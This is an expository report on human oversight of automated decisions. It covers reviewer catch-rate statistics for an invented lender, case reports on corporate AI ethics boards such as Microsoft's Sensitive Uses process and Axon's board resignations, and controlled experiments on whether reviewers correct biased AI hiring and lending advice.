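The invented lender's AI recommends 2,000 refusals a week. Of these, 120 are wrong, meaning that the lender would have approved the loan if it had applied its own rules to the full and correct facts. Five reviewers work 35 hours each, or 175 hours in total, so they can spend 5.25 minutes on each file if they have no meetings, breaks or training. If they spend only 28 hours each on files, the time per file falls to 4.2 minutes.

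They catch 48 of the 120 wrong refusals and wrongly overturn 38 of the 1,880 correct ones. The lender therefore ends the week with 72 wrong refusals and 38 wrong approvals:

accuracy before review = (2,000 − 120) / 2,000 = 94.0%

accuracy after review = (2,000 − 72 − 38) / 2,000 = 94.5%

These figures don't show that the reviewers serve two groups of applicants very differently. A finance director who saw only the figures might ask why the bank pays five people to raise accuracy by half a percentage point, while a head of compliance might be pleased with the improvement.

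| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals recommended | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Caught by reviewers | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Missed | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% | 40% |

The reviewers reduced wrong refusals in both groups, but by a larger proportion in group A, so group B's share of them rose from a third to 44%.

One bad week could be an accident. If the reviewers were equally good with both groups and caught 40% of errors in each, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how much it would vary by chance) would be

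√[0.4 × 0.6 × (1/80 + 1/40)] = 0.095

The actual gap is 0.30, about three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in well under one week in a hundred. If the reviewers caught half the errors in group B too, 12 more people would get loans each week, but accuracy would rise only to 95.1%.

### The scorecard

Suppose each group accounts for 1,000 of the 2,000 refusals. The lender could put the following figures on one page, beside the model's accuracy and response time.

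| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Correct refusals wrongly overturned | 30 of 920 (3.3%) | 8 of 960 (0.8%) |
| Override rate | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Average time per file | 6.0 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Planted wrong refusals caught in an earlier four-week trial | 41 of 80 (51%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |
| Appeals upheld | 9 of 15 (60%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
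| Overrides with a recorded reason | 100% | 100% |

Group A just meets the minimum of 50% in the lender's register. Group B fails it, and the 30-point gap between the groups is three times the permitted maximum. The other rows show that reviewers spend less time on group B's files and overturn fewer of its refusals, both correct and wrong, so they may be demanding stronger evidence before they override (a higher criterion, in signal detection theory). The manager should look at the files before deciding, because group B's applications could also contain less information or a kind of error that is harder to see.

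The *catch rate* is the most important figure and the hardest to get, because no one can observe whether a person who was refused a loan would have repaid it. The lender could ask experienced officers to re-examine a random sample, but 200 files would contain only about 12 wrong refusals, about 4 of them from group B. The catch rate also means little unless the lender knows how many correct refusals the reviewers overturned.

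*Planted test cases* avoid the shortage of known errors. The lender mixes invented files with known answers into the queue and makes sure that no letters go out for them. Eighty files a week, half of them correct refusals, would take about 7 of the 175 hours. But if the planted errors, such as an income with a missing zero, are cruder than real ones, the results will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the invented applicants. With 20 planted errors per group each week, a true gap of 30 percentage points would be only about twice the standard error, so the lender is right to pool four weeks of results.

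A low *override rate* may mean that the model is good or that the review is nominal. If the model makes 20 mistakes in one week and reviewers catch them all, the catch rate is 100%. If it makes 120 in another week and they catch 20, the catch rate is 17%. The override rate is 1% in both weeks, provided the reviewers overturn no correct refusals. A target for overrides would make things worse, because reviewers who were short of it could reverse a few decisions just to meet it.

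*Time per case* can show that careful review was impossible, but not that it took place, because a file may stay open while the officer answers the phone. A few long cases can also raise the average. If reviewers spend 45 minutes on each of 100 difficult files, they have only about 3 minutes for each of the others.

The success rate of *appeals* is slightly higher for group B, but only 3 people in that group appealed, compared with 15 in group A. If every successful appeal came from someone the reviewers missed, 31 wrongly refused people remain in group A and 30 in group B. The model made twice as many mistakes about group A, and the review and appeals together almost eliminated the difference. The lender therefore has to report how many people appeal as well as how many succeed. Few appeals may mean that people are satisfied or that they did not understand the letter.

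*Recorded reasons* are easy to count but also easy to fake, since an officer can paste "income verified" into every box. If the lender asks for a reason only when she overrides the model, agreeing becomes the quicker choice. The lender would do better to ask for a short reason whether she agrees or overrides, and have a colleague check twenty of them against the files each week.

### When the threshold conflicts with speed or cost

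Suppose a trial shows that reviewers reach 50% in both groups if they have 12 minutes per file. Reading 2,000 files a week would then take 400 hours and require 12 reviewers instead of 5. The lender also promises applicants an answer within a week, and the head of operations has a fixed budget.

The lender could have its reviewers read fewer files. If it sorts the refusals by severity, reversibility and uncertainty, five reviewers can spend 12 minutes on each of the top 800, which takes 160 hours. If those 800 contain 90 of the 120 wrong refusals and the reviewers catch 60% of them, they will catch 54, six more than now. But the other 30 wrongly refused applicants can have their refusals corrected only if they appeal, and nobody reads 1,200 of the refusals before they go out. In the EU, the lender would need one of the GDPR's legal grounds for those fully automated refusals. It would also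 have to check that the sorting does not push group B to the bottom of the queue.

The lender could also hire seven reviewers, allow two weeks for refusals, or use the model for fewer kinds of loan. It cannot choose between these options on accuracy, which, as we have seen, changes little. Under IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (IEEE 7000, 2021), projects balance commitments on time and budget with the long-term values of social responsiveness and accountability, but a project manager needs a more definite rule. The standard's ranking step suggests one. If the lender has ranked fairness above speed, the fairness threshold is a minimum, and managers look for the cheapest and fastest arrangement that meets it.

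Sometimes no affordable arrangement will meet the threshold. Microsoft says in the 2022 Standard that it is "seldom clear" how to trade a system's performance against smaller differences between groups, and tells teams to consult a lawyer and document the trade-off. If the lender decides to accept a catch rate of 40% for three months while it trains new staff, the owner of the threshold, not the head of operations, should sign the exception. The exception should state the reason, the number of people it is likely to harm and an end date. By contrast, Goal A5's plan for an unmet criterion lasts until someone closes the gap, so it could continue indefinitely.

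### Can a number stand for a value?

Critics of this approach argue that numbers reduce a value to what can be counted. When a gap of 9 points passes the lender's threshold, staff may conclude that it is fair. Managers then focus on the catch rate because it is on the scorecard, while nobody asks whether the refusal letters humiliate people. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the challenges for its own method.

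Some evidence suggests that the worry is justified even for ordinary technical metrics. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on the diaries of two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot and on interviews with eight AI experts. The first prototype relied on product manuals, which often differed from how support staff actually solved problems, so the team rebuilt it around knowledge that people had written and could update. The researchers found a recurring tension between automated metrics and human judgement. Metrics allowed teams to evaluate at scale, while human evaluation took so much time that teams used it selectively, particularly when the metrics disagreed with what they saw in operation. A team that works this way may never ask a person to check a faulty metric if nobody has noticed the fault.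 The study is small, the engineers wrote about their own project, and the researchers recruited the experts through their own networks. But Microsoft also reports that its researchers found significant validity gaps in common safety metrics, including those in which one AI system grades another.

The best reply is that refusing to count also harms people. The lender's reviewers may believe that they treat everyone alike, and only a count would reveal the 32 people in group B whom they missed. The lender can also keep the requirement in words, as IEEE 7000 does, and treat the number as a test of one part of it. Missing the threshold is then strong evidence that something is wrong, but the lender could meet it and still have problems that this test doesn't detect.

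This answers the objection better for fairness between groups than for dignity, which any count would measure only crudely. Goal A5 allows rubrics as well as metrics, so an organization can have people judge quality against a written description. Every quarter, the lender could ask six people it once turned down to read twenty of its letters and mark the ones they would have been ashamed to receive. It could then rewrite the letters without first turning the answers into a score.

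## Case reports of review bodies inside companies

Tests such as Microsoft's Goal A5 help a company check a system it has already decided to build. They do not settle whether to build the system or sell it to a particular customer. These are human-in-command decisions, and several large companies refer the contested ones to a committee. Outsiders know these committees mainly from case reports, in which a company or a former member describes what happened.

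### How a request reaches a decision at Microsoft

Microsoft reviews contested uses of AI through its Sensitive Uses process. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated Microsoft training page, describes one request that went through it. A law enforcement agency wanted a face-recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

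The process starts when an employee notices that a request is sensitive. Microsoft trains its staff, including salespeople, to look for three triggers. Under the current wording, a case needs review if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict someone's human rights. The invented lender's credit model would meet the first trigger. The training page has an older version of the first trigger, which covers the denial of services such as loans, housing or healthcare. The current wording also clearly covers a system that moves patients down a waiting list without denying them care.

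At Microsoft, an employee reports a case through a central tool, which sends it to a local Responsible AI Champ, a colleague who promotes the company's AI rules. The Champ gathers the facts with the project team and the central Office of Responsible AI, assesses the likely effects on individuals and society, and looks for an earlier decision on a similar case. If there is no precedent, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to the Sensitive Uses Working Group of an internal committee called Aether. Harder cases can go to the full committee, which advises the company's senior leaders, who decide novel, high-impact cases.

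The working group decided on each of the agency's three uses separately. It refused to support use in traffic stops because neither the technology nor the conditions around it were mature enough to prevent harm when the system made a mistake. Microsoft adds that misidentification can lead to wrongful arrests, and that studies have found more such errors for women and minorities. After Microsoft explained the problem, the agency dropped the idea.

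The group approved the two prison uses, but only as a proof of concept and with conditions. People had to keep appropriate control over the system, and the agency and Microsoft had to exchange feedback. The agency also had to train the staff who would use the system, and return to Microsoft before extending it to anything else. None of the published conditions gives a prisoner a way to contest a wrong match.

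The group called the traffic-stop system "premature", so the agency could ask again when the software makes fewer mistakes. If the group had objected to police identifying every driver they stop, its refusal would have lasted longer, because better accuracy would not resolve that objection.

The process also depends on employees reporting cases, and a salesperson who reports one may lose a sale. For generative AI products, Microsoft now asks staff a few factual questions and uses their answers to assign the requirements automatically, with quality checks. This relies less on employees' judgement of what counts as sensitive, although they can still answer incorrectly. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

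### What the number of reviews leaves out

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so nearly a quarter of them arrived in those twelve months. More than 30% of the year's cases concerned AI agents or similar systems. Nearly 30% were custom systems for customers, and about a tenth of those (roughly 13 cases) were in financial services.

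These counts do not show how often review changed or stopped a product, and Microsoft does not give that figure alongside them. The training page says the company has "at times" advised teams not to proceed, which is too vague to show how often this happened.

The published examples do not show what the reviews changed. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a Sensitive Uses review because it can act by itself. It now refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics, and it can access only data that its user can already open. Microsoft released it in stages between March and June 2026. These are sensible limits, but Microsoft does not say which ones the reviewers required and which the product team had already planned.

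Even a published refusal rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each review 450 cases. One refuses 20, while the other refuses none because its staff have learned which ideas will fail and no longer submit them. The second company's review may have prevented more harm. Withdrawn cases are also hard to classify. The police agency gave up its traffic-stop plan after hearing Microsoft's objections, which a company could record as a refusal or as the customer's choice. A useful account would give the number of cases approved unchanged, approved with changes, refused, and withdrawn after advice, as well as the number in which senior leaders overruled the reviewers.

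### IBM's board

IBM set up its AI Ethics Board in 2019 and has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. In a report on the board's first five years, IBM (2024) quotes eight members, all of whom work for IBM in areas such as research, privacy, public policy and product management.

At IBM, a trained employee in each business unit, called an AI Ethics Focal Point, reviews proposed uses first. The assessment covers the data used to develop the technology, who will use it and where, and whether it could have harmful secondary uses. The Focal Point deals with the ordinary risks and passes difficult cases to the board. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of senior leaders, oversees the board and, according to IBM, helps set how much risk the company will accept.

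The board's formal role seems to have grown. One of IBM's early commitments was to create a board to "discuss, advise and guide", according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. IBM now describes the board's mission as governance and decision-making. The 2024 report explains that assessments lead to guardrails for each use, but it gives no example of a refusal and no count of cases.

According to IBM (2023), all employees can see the results of the board's reviews. An engineer could therefore notice if the board had allowed another unit something it refused hers. Job applicants ranked by an IBM system do not have this access. The company also uses past decisions to handle new ones. IBM's job advertisement *Governance and Enablement Officer* (2026) is for someone to write "precedent-based guidance" on high-risk uses, to speed up review and approvals. Precedents help a board treat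 similar cases the same way, but they can also lead it to repeat an early mistake in many later decisions.

### SAP, TELUS and Telefónica

Three companies described their arrangements to the AI Company Data Initiative, and Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO published the accounts.

The software company SAP has a steering committee that includes top management and meets twice a year. Managers from business and technology departments hold quarterly reviews, and a group of technical experts and project leads meets every month to deal with immediate problems. New laws or high-impact projects can trigger extra reviews. The meetings mostly concern SAP's AI rules and how well those rules work. The account does not explain who would decide if a project lead and an ethics specialist disagreed about a single product.

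Telefónica, a Spanish telecoms company, puts its Global Compliance Officer in charge of AI governance. Its board of directors approved its AI principles in 2024, and each business unit has specially trained Responsible AI Champions. A compliance officer may be better placed than a product manager to resist a profitable but harmful idea, although the account does not mention a power to stop one.

TELUS gives affected people a more direct role through its Indigenous Advisory Council, which advises on AI ethics, particularly where it concerns Indigenous peoples. With the council's guidance, the company concluded that AI-generated images of Indigenous peoples could spread stereotypes and errors, so it publicly promised not to make any. TELUS also runs "purple team" tests, some of them in public, in which people with different backgrounds and levels of technical skill look for faults in a system.

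| Company | Who takes part | Reported powers | How a case moves up | What is open to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Champs, an expert working group, senior leaders | Refuse a use, or support it with conditions | From Champ to working group, Aether Committee and senior leaders | Yearly totals and selected cases |
| IBM | Employees from many departments | Make decisions and set guardrails | From Focal Point to board, under a committee of senior leaders | Results, to all employees |
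| SAP | Top management, department managers, technical experts | Review the rules and monitor performance | Three levels of meeting, with no route described for a single case | No decisions reported |
| TELUS | An Indigenous Advisory Council, testers from outside the company | Advise and find faults | Not described | One public promise |
| Telefónica | Board of directors, compliance officer, Champions | Approve principles and oversee compliance | Not described for a single case | Guidelines, to all employees |

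Only Microsoft's account includes a use that reviewers refused to a named type of customer.

### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. According to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*, its eight members were to meet four times a year. Shi (2019), in *Google caves in to employee activism... this time*, reports that they would be unpaid. CDRinfo quotes a passage in which Google wanted the council to consider difficult questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and to offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work". That description gave the council no power to stop a product.

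The choice of members drew immediate objections. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees published an open letter that called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed the petition to remove her, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019). Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had already resigned because he did not think the council was the right place for this work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*.

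Google ended the council on 4 April. In a statement quoted in BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, the company explained that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Google's council lasted nine days, which is too short to tell whether outsiders would have restrained the company. The case does show that people won't necessarily trust a member just because that member is an outsider. A council on contested questions arguably needs people who disagree, and one made up only of people the staff liked would have been less independent. But Google picked the members itself, and many employees believed that one of them was hostile to groups of people the company's products would affect. Google could have asked those groups for nominations first.

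Employees had more influence at Google than the council did. Google issued its AI principles, which the council was supposed to help apply, after an employee revolt forced the company to retreat from a military cloud-computing contract.

### Axon's drones

Axon makes Taser stun guns and other police technology. Its AI Ethics Board had about a dozen members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The board spent more than a year considering whether Axon should put a Taser on a drone.

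In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small pilot study, in which police would use the drone only when it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says the board also set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and had begun work on a public report.

On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a very different plan. It would station armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that streamed live video. The board had never considered this use and had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance. Before the announcement, members asked the company to pull back, but it went ahead. On 6 June nine of them resigned. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had not voted against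 it. The members who resigned were probably responding to how Axon had treated the board as well as to the drone itself.

Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, compared the Taser drones to fire sprinklers, which prevent a disaster or limit its effects. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that he argued the idea had to be part of the public conversation about school safety. Barry Friedman, a member of the company's ethics board, replied that Smith was "jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Smith regretted that the board members had resigned before the company could address their technical questions.

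Axon halted the plan as the members resigned. The resignations probably contributed to that decision, but many other people had also objected. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked those who had protested on social media. Axon remained interested in drones and by September 2023 had bought a company that makes military ones, The Markup reported.

The members who resigned credited the board with earlier keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. Axon had also set up a coalition of community leaders because the board insisted that communities, not the police, should be Axon's ultimate customers. But the members knew that they were "advisory only", and Axon had rejected their advice before, so their influence depended on Axon's willingness to listen.

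### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing is when a company uses talk of ethics, or an ethics committee, to look responsible without changing what it does. When Google's council ended, the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker praised the people who had demanded ethics that "center justice, not ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". The broader and more usual charge is that a company can mention its committee to customers and legislators while keeping the right to ignore it, and that legislators may then see less need for a law. Such a committee costs very little, especially if its members are unpaid.

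On IBM's responsible technology page, the co-chairs of its review board, Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi, compare governance to a car's brakes, which "aren't there to stop us" but allow the company to drive faster. Good brakes do let a driver go faster safely, but only if they can stop the car, so the comparison holds only if governance can stop a project.

Defenders reply that internal bodies can stop harmful uses before any law applies. Microsoft refused the traffic-stop system without waiting for a ban, and Axon's board kept facial recognition out of police products through advice alone. EFF similarly argues that because police can be unaccountable and have many sources of money for surveillance technology, the companies that sell it to them are another place to apply pressure.

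This evidence shows that internal review bodies can have an effect, but not that they can replace a law. A customer whom Microsoft refuses can go to another supplier, and a company can reverse its own policy at any time. Axon's board seems to have understood these limits, since it used its position to support regulation. It encouraged the company to back legislation on licence-plate readers, although other internal bodies could oppose such laws, and its members valued the chance to tell lawmakers what the industry was planning.

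### Veto, independence and published refusals

A body with the *power to veto* can stop a use even if the product team and its managers want to go ahead. Axon's board lacked this power. Microsoft's working group could refuse the police request, but senior leaders decide novel, high-impact cases, which are probably the ones where the company would lose most by refusing. A company's leaders will always want some way to overrule a committee, but company rules could at least require them to do so in writing, give reasons, and inform the board of directors.

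Independent members do not depend on the company for salary or promotion, so they are more likely to object to a profitable product, and they can resign in public if the company ignores them. But they know less about the company's technology and may see only what it shows them. Their independence is weak if the company can dismiss them or quickly dissolve the whole body, as Google did. Fixed terms would help, as would letting affected groups nominate some members.

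Published refusals let outsiders check whether a company applies its values consistently. Companies can reasonably object that a refusal may reveal a customer's plans or a secret product. But Microsoft described the police case in some detail without naming the agency, so confidentiality does not always prevent publication. The company should also report whether its conditions were met. In its account of the prison system, Microsoft does not say whether the agency trained its staff.

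Each feature is weak without the others. If the invented lender gives a veto to a committee of its own sales managers, they may never use it. If it appoints independent members who can only advise, it can ignore their advice, as Axon did. If it publishes its refusals but sends the committee only trivial cases, the list will look impressive even though the committee never reviewed the credit model. None of the five companies in the table reports all three features, so outsiders have to take much of their good conduct on trust. This does not prove that the companies are ethics washing.

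### Who writes the case reports

Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves. Microsoft chose which request to use in its training material, and IBM's anniversary report quotes board members praising their own board. The accounts from Vodafone, SAP, TELUS and Telefónica rest mainly on unverified information from the companies. Critics also have interests. The most detailed account of the Axon dispute comes from the people who resigned, and EFF disclosed that one of them was its own lawyer.

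Case reports also make bodies with outside members look worse than internal ones. When Axon ignored its board, nine people could tell the newspapers. If a committee of employees loses a similar argument, its members will probably not go public, and no case report will appear. The absence of a scandal at IBM or SAP is therefore weak evidence that these companies follow their reviewers' advice.

One well-documented refusal shows that an internal body can stop a use, but selected cases can't show how often this happens. An outside auditor could find out with fairly little work by drawing 60 of Microsoft's 450 cases at random and comparing each proposal before review with what the company released. If review had changed 5% of all the cases, the chance of finding no changed cases in the sample would be about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰). An auditor who found none could therefore be fairly confident that review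 changed fewer than 5% of the cases.

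## Controlled experiments on whether reviewers correct unfair AI

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign reviewers to different AI systems. If reviewers given a biased AI make less fair decisions than the others, the AI is very likely the cause, because the groups otherwise differed only by chance. A company's case reports cannot establish this, since nobody knows what its reviewers would have done with a different system.

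For years, most experiments of this kind measured accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. They also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, but as systems improve, adding a person will lower accuracy on more tasks. The case for a reviewer will then depend more on other values, such as fairness.

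### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

The largest fairness experiment covered here comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It tested whether biased AI advice makes people discriminate more than they would alone, and whether unbiased advice makes them discriminate less. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results.

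In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring task, each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. For the lending task, each received a loan of 100 points (worth €4.30), which tripled to 300 points, and decided how many to repay. The average applicant got 61 sums right and repaid 108 points.

The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. The fair AI considered age, education, income and an "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The other, which they call generic, also considered gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

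That summer, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI (460 people), with the fair AI (474) or with the discriminatory one (477). Those with an AI saw its grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had affected the grade. They were also told whether relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. They could ignore its advice, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

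| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Reviewers favoured women | No clear preference | Choices shifted towards men |
| Nationality | German reviewers favoured Germans | No improvement | Reviewers chose fewer Italians |
| Average repayment on a loan of 100 points | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repayment if reviewers had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Average sums completed by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
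| Sums if reviewers had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, reviewers choosing between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike picked the woman about 54% of the time. The published coefficients also imply that German reviewers chose an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian reviewers chose each about equally often. These biases are small for one decision, but over 1,000 decisions the gender bias would give women about 540 places and men about 460.

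Reviewers were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and they followed neither very much. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre team behind the study, wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". They ignored good and bad advice alike, but reviewers have to treat the two differently to protect fairness.

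The AI's influence was weak but still changed who was chosen. The fair AI removed the preference for women, which helped men. The team's publications differ on what the discriminatory AI did. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The results chapter of the longer report describes a smaller bias against men overall and a reversal among male reviewers. Both publications plot these shifts but don't give the numbers.

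The results for nationality are a clearer warning. The discriminatory AI made reviewers less likely to choose Italians, and the effect was larger on Italian reviewers, who had not been biased against Italians when they worked alone. The fair AI did not use nationality, but German reviewers who used it still favoured Germans, which shows that reviewers can still see a characteristic in the file and be influenced by it after it has been removed from the model.

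Reviewers' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. The researchers had also worried that even a fair AI might help prejudiced reviewers discriminate more precisely, by giving them a reliable baseline to adjust, but they did not find this.

The table shows that reviewers earned no more than if they had picked applicants at random, and access to an AI did not help them. Following the discriminatory AI would have raised the average repayment by 10 points. However, the table probably overstates the performance of both AIs, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants and did not keep a separate test set. Reviewers were also paid only for performance, so those who rejected the discriminatory AI's preferred applicant for the sake of fairness could expect to earn less, which is fairly realistic.

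### What the reviewers thought they were doing

Before choosing, the professionals rated how much each characteristic mattered to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and 10% called nationality irrelevant. Afterwards, they ranked fairness and efficiency about equally.

Participants rated the discriminatory AI as fair as the other AI, although the researchers had told them what it did. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. When an organization asks its reviewers whether they correct unfair outputs, their answers will therefore be sincere but may have little to do with their decisions.

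Thirteen participants later gave one-hour interviews, and seven of them joined group workshops. They generally liked AI for processing data but doubted that it could judge a person, and they thought they were better at weighing one case as a whole. (The experiment gives little support for this, though it also denied them a real interview, which is where they expected to learn most.)

Company norms came up repeatedly in the interviews. Most interviewees did not know whether their employer had an organized way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. Several would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy, and they tended to put their employer's instructions above their own doubts. One remarked that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also reports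 that professionals often put company interests before fairness.

This suggests that fitting intentions, one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective reviewer, depend partly on the employer. A credit officer may care about fairness and still believe that her job is to represent the bank. If a written rule put fairness before profit in decisions to refuse credit, she could at least not claim that nobody had told her. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, but they had little reason to invent it, since it does not flatter them.

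The interviewees also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend both, along with checking overrides and monitoring final outcomes for bias, but they did not test any of these proposals.

### Following a biased shortlist

In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people followed the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, who were recruited online and not selected for hiring experience (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to help the researchers identify inattentive participants.

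Participants who chose only qualified people had to give one group two places and the other group one. The researchers counted how often White candidates got the extra place. Everyone did one round without AI and then, in random order, saw recommendations with no bias, moderate bias and severe bias. The researchers simulated these recommendations, basing the moderate bias on how strongly three real language models favoured White candidates when ranking résumés, and reversed its direction for some participants. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates of one group and neither of the other.

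| What the AI did | High-status jobs: AI favoured White candidates | High-status jobs: people did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no recommendation | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Treated groups equally | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favoured the others | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
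| Severely favoured White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severely favoured the others | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They resisted severe bias a little, but still went along with it in 85% to 91% of choices. Without the AI, participants treated the groups about equally, so they had not brought the bias with them.

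People who considered the AI's recommendations unimportant were not well protected from its bias either. They changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against those stereotypes. They may have recognized only the familiar prejudice. A reviewer trained only on well-known kinds of discrimination could likewise miss an unusual bias in a model.

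These results can be read more charitably. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so someone could reasonably use the AI to break a tie, and no single shortlist was wrong. The unfairness was in the pattern across shortlists, as it was with the lender's refusals of applicants from one poor district, although here people could see a severe bias on the screen. Forcing people to favour one group also turns a slight preference into a clear choice.

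Some details weaken the comparison. The round without AI always came first, so practice or boredom may account for part of the change. Of 2,300 rounds, the researchers also dropped 345 in which people picked the unqualified candidate and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a shift of 40 points.

### Why one group ignored the AI and the other copied it

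The European professionals compared applicants who differed in income, age and education, and many had firm views about which of these mattered. The American participants were timed and had little to distinguish their candidates. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were less likely to rely too heavily on AI when the task was easy. They also cite an experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied on AI less once they noticed its bias.

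Whether reviewers notice that an AI is unfair cannot fully explain whether they correct it, because the European reviewers knew which AI they had. Their professional experience may have made them more confident in their own judgement, but it didn't improve their choices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

A low rate of agreement with the model therefore does not prove to the lender that its officers review fairly. Officers reproduce the model's bias when they copy it and may apply their own when they ignore it, and they do not correct the model in either case.

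### Tests of remedies

In the European experiment, correcting the lending model before anyone used it had a measurable effect on fairness. But leaving out gender and nationality also lowered the model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5% and reduced the return from following its advice by about 5 points on a loan of 100. Reviewers' returns were only 2.6 points lower than those of reviewers with the discriminatory AI, because they followed the advice so little.

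The American researchers had some participants take an implicit association test, which employers already use in training on unconscious bias, before choosing candidates. In this test, which took about five minutes, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate which ideas they associate, in this case race and social status. Participants who took it first showed less of the stereotyped pattern in which White people get the high-status jobs. For those jobs, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came from low-status jobs, where preference for Asian candidates fell by about 13%.

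This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. The effect of task order varied significantly with job status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The reported effect also concerns stereotyped choices in general, so it does not establish that the test made people less likely to follow the AI. Test scores did not predict people's choices, which suggests that a simple reminder about stereotypes might work as well. Because all the serious candidates were equally qualified, the experiment could not show whether the test leads people to override correct recommendations.

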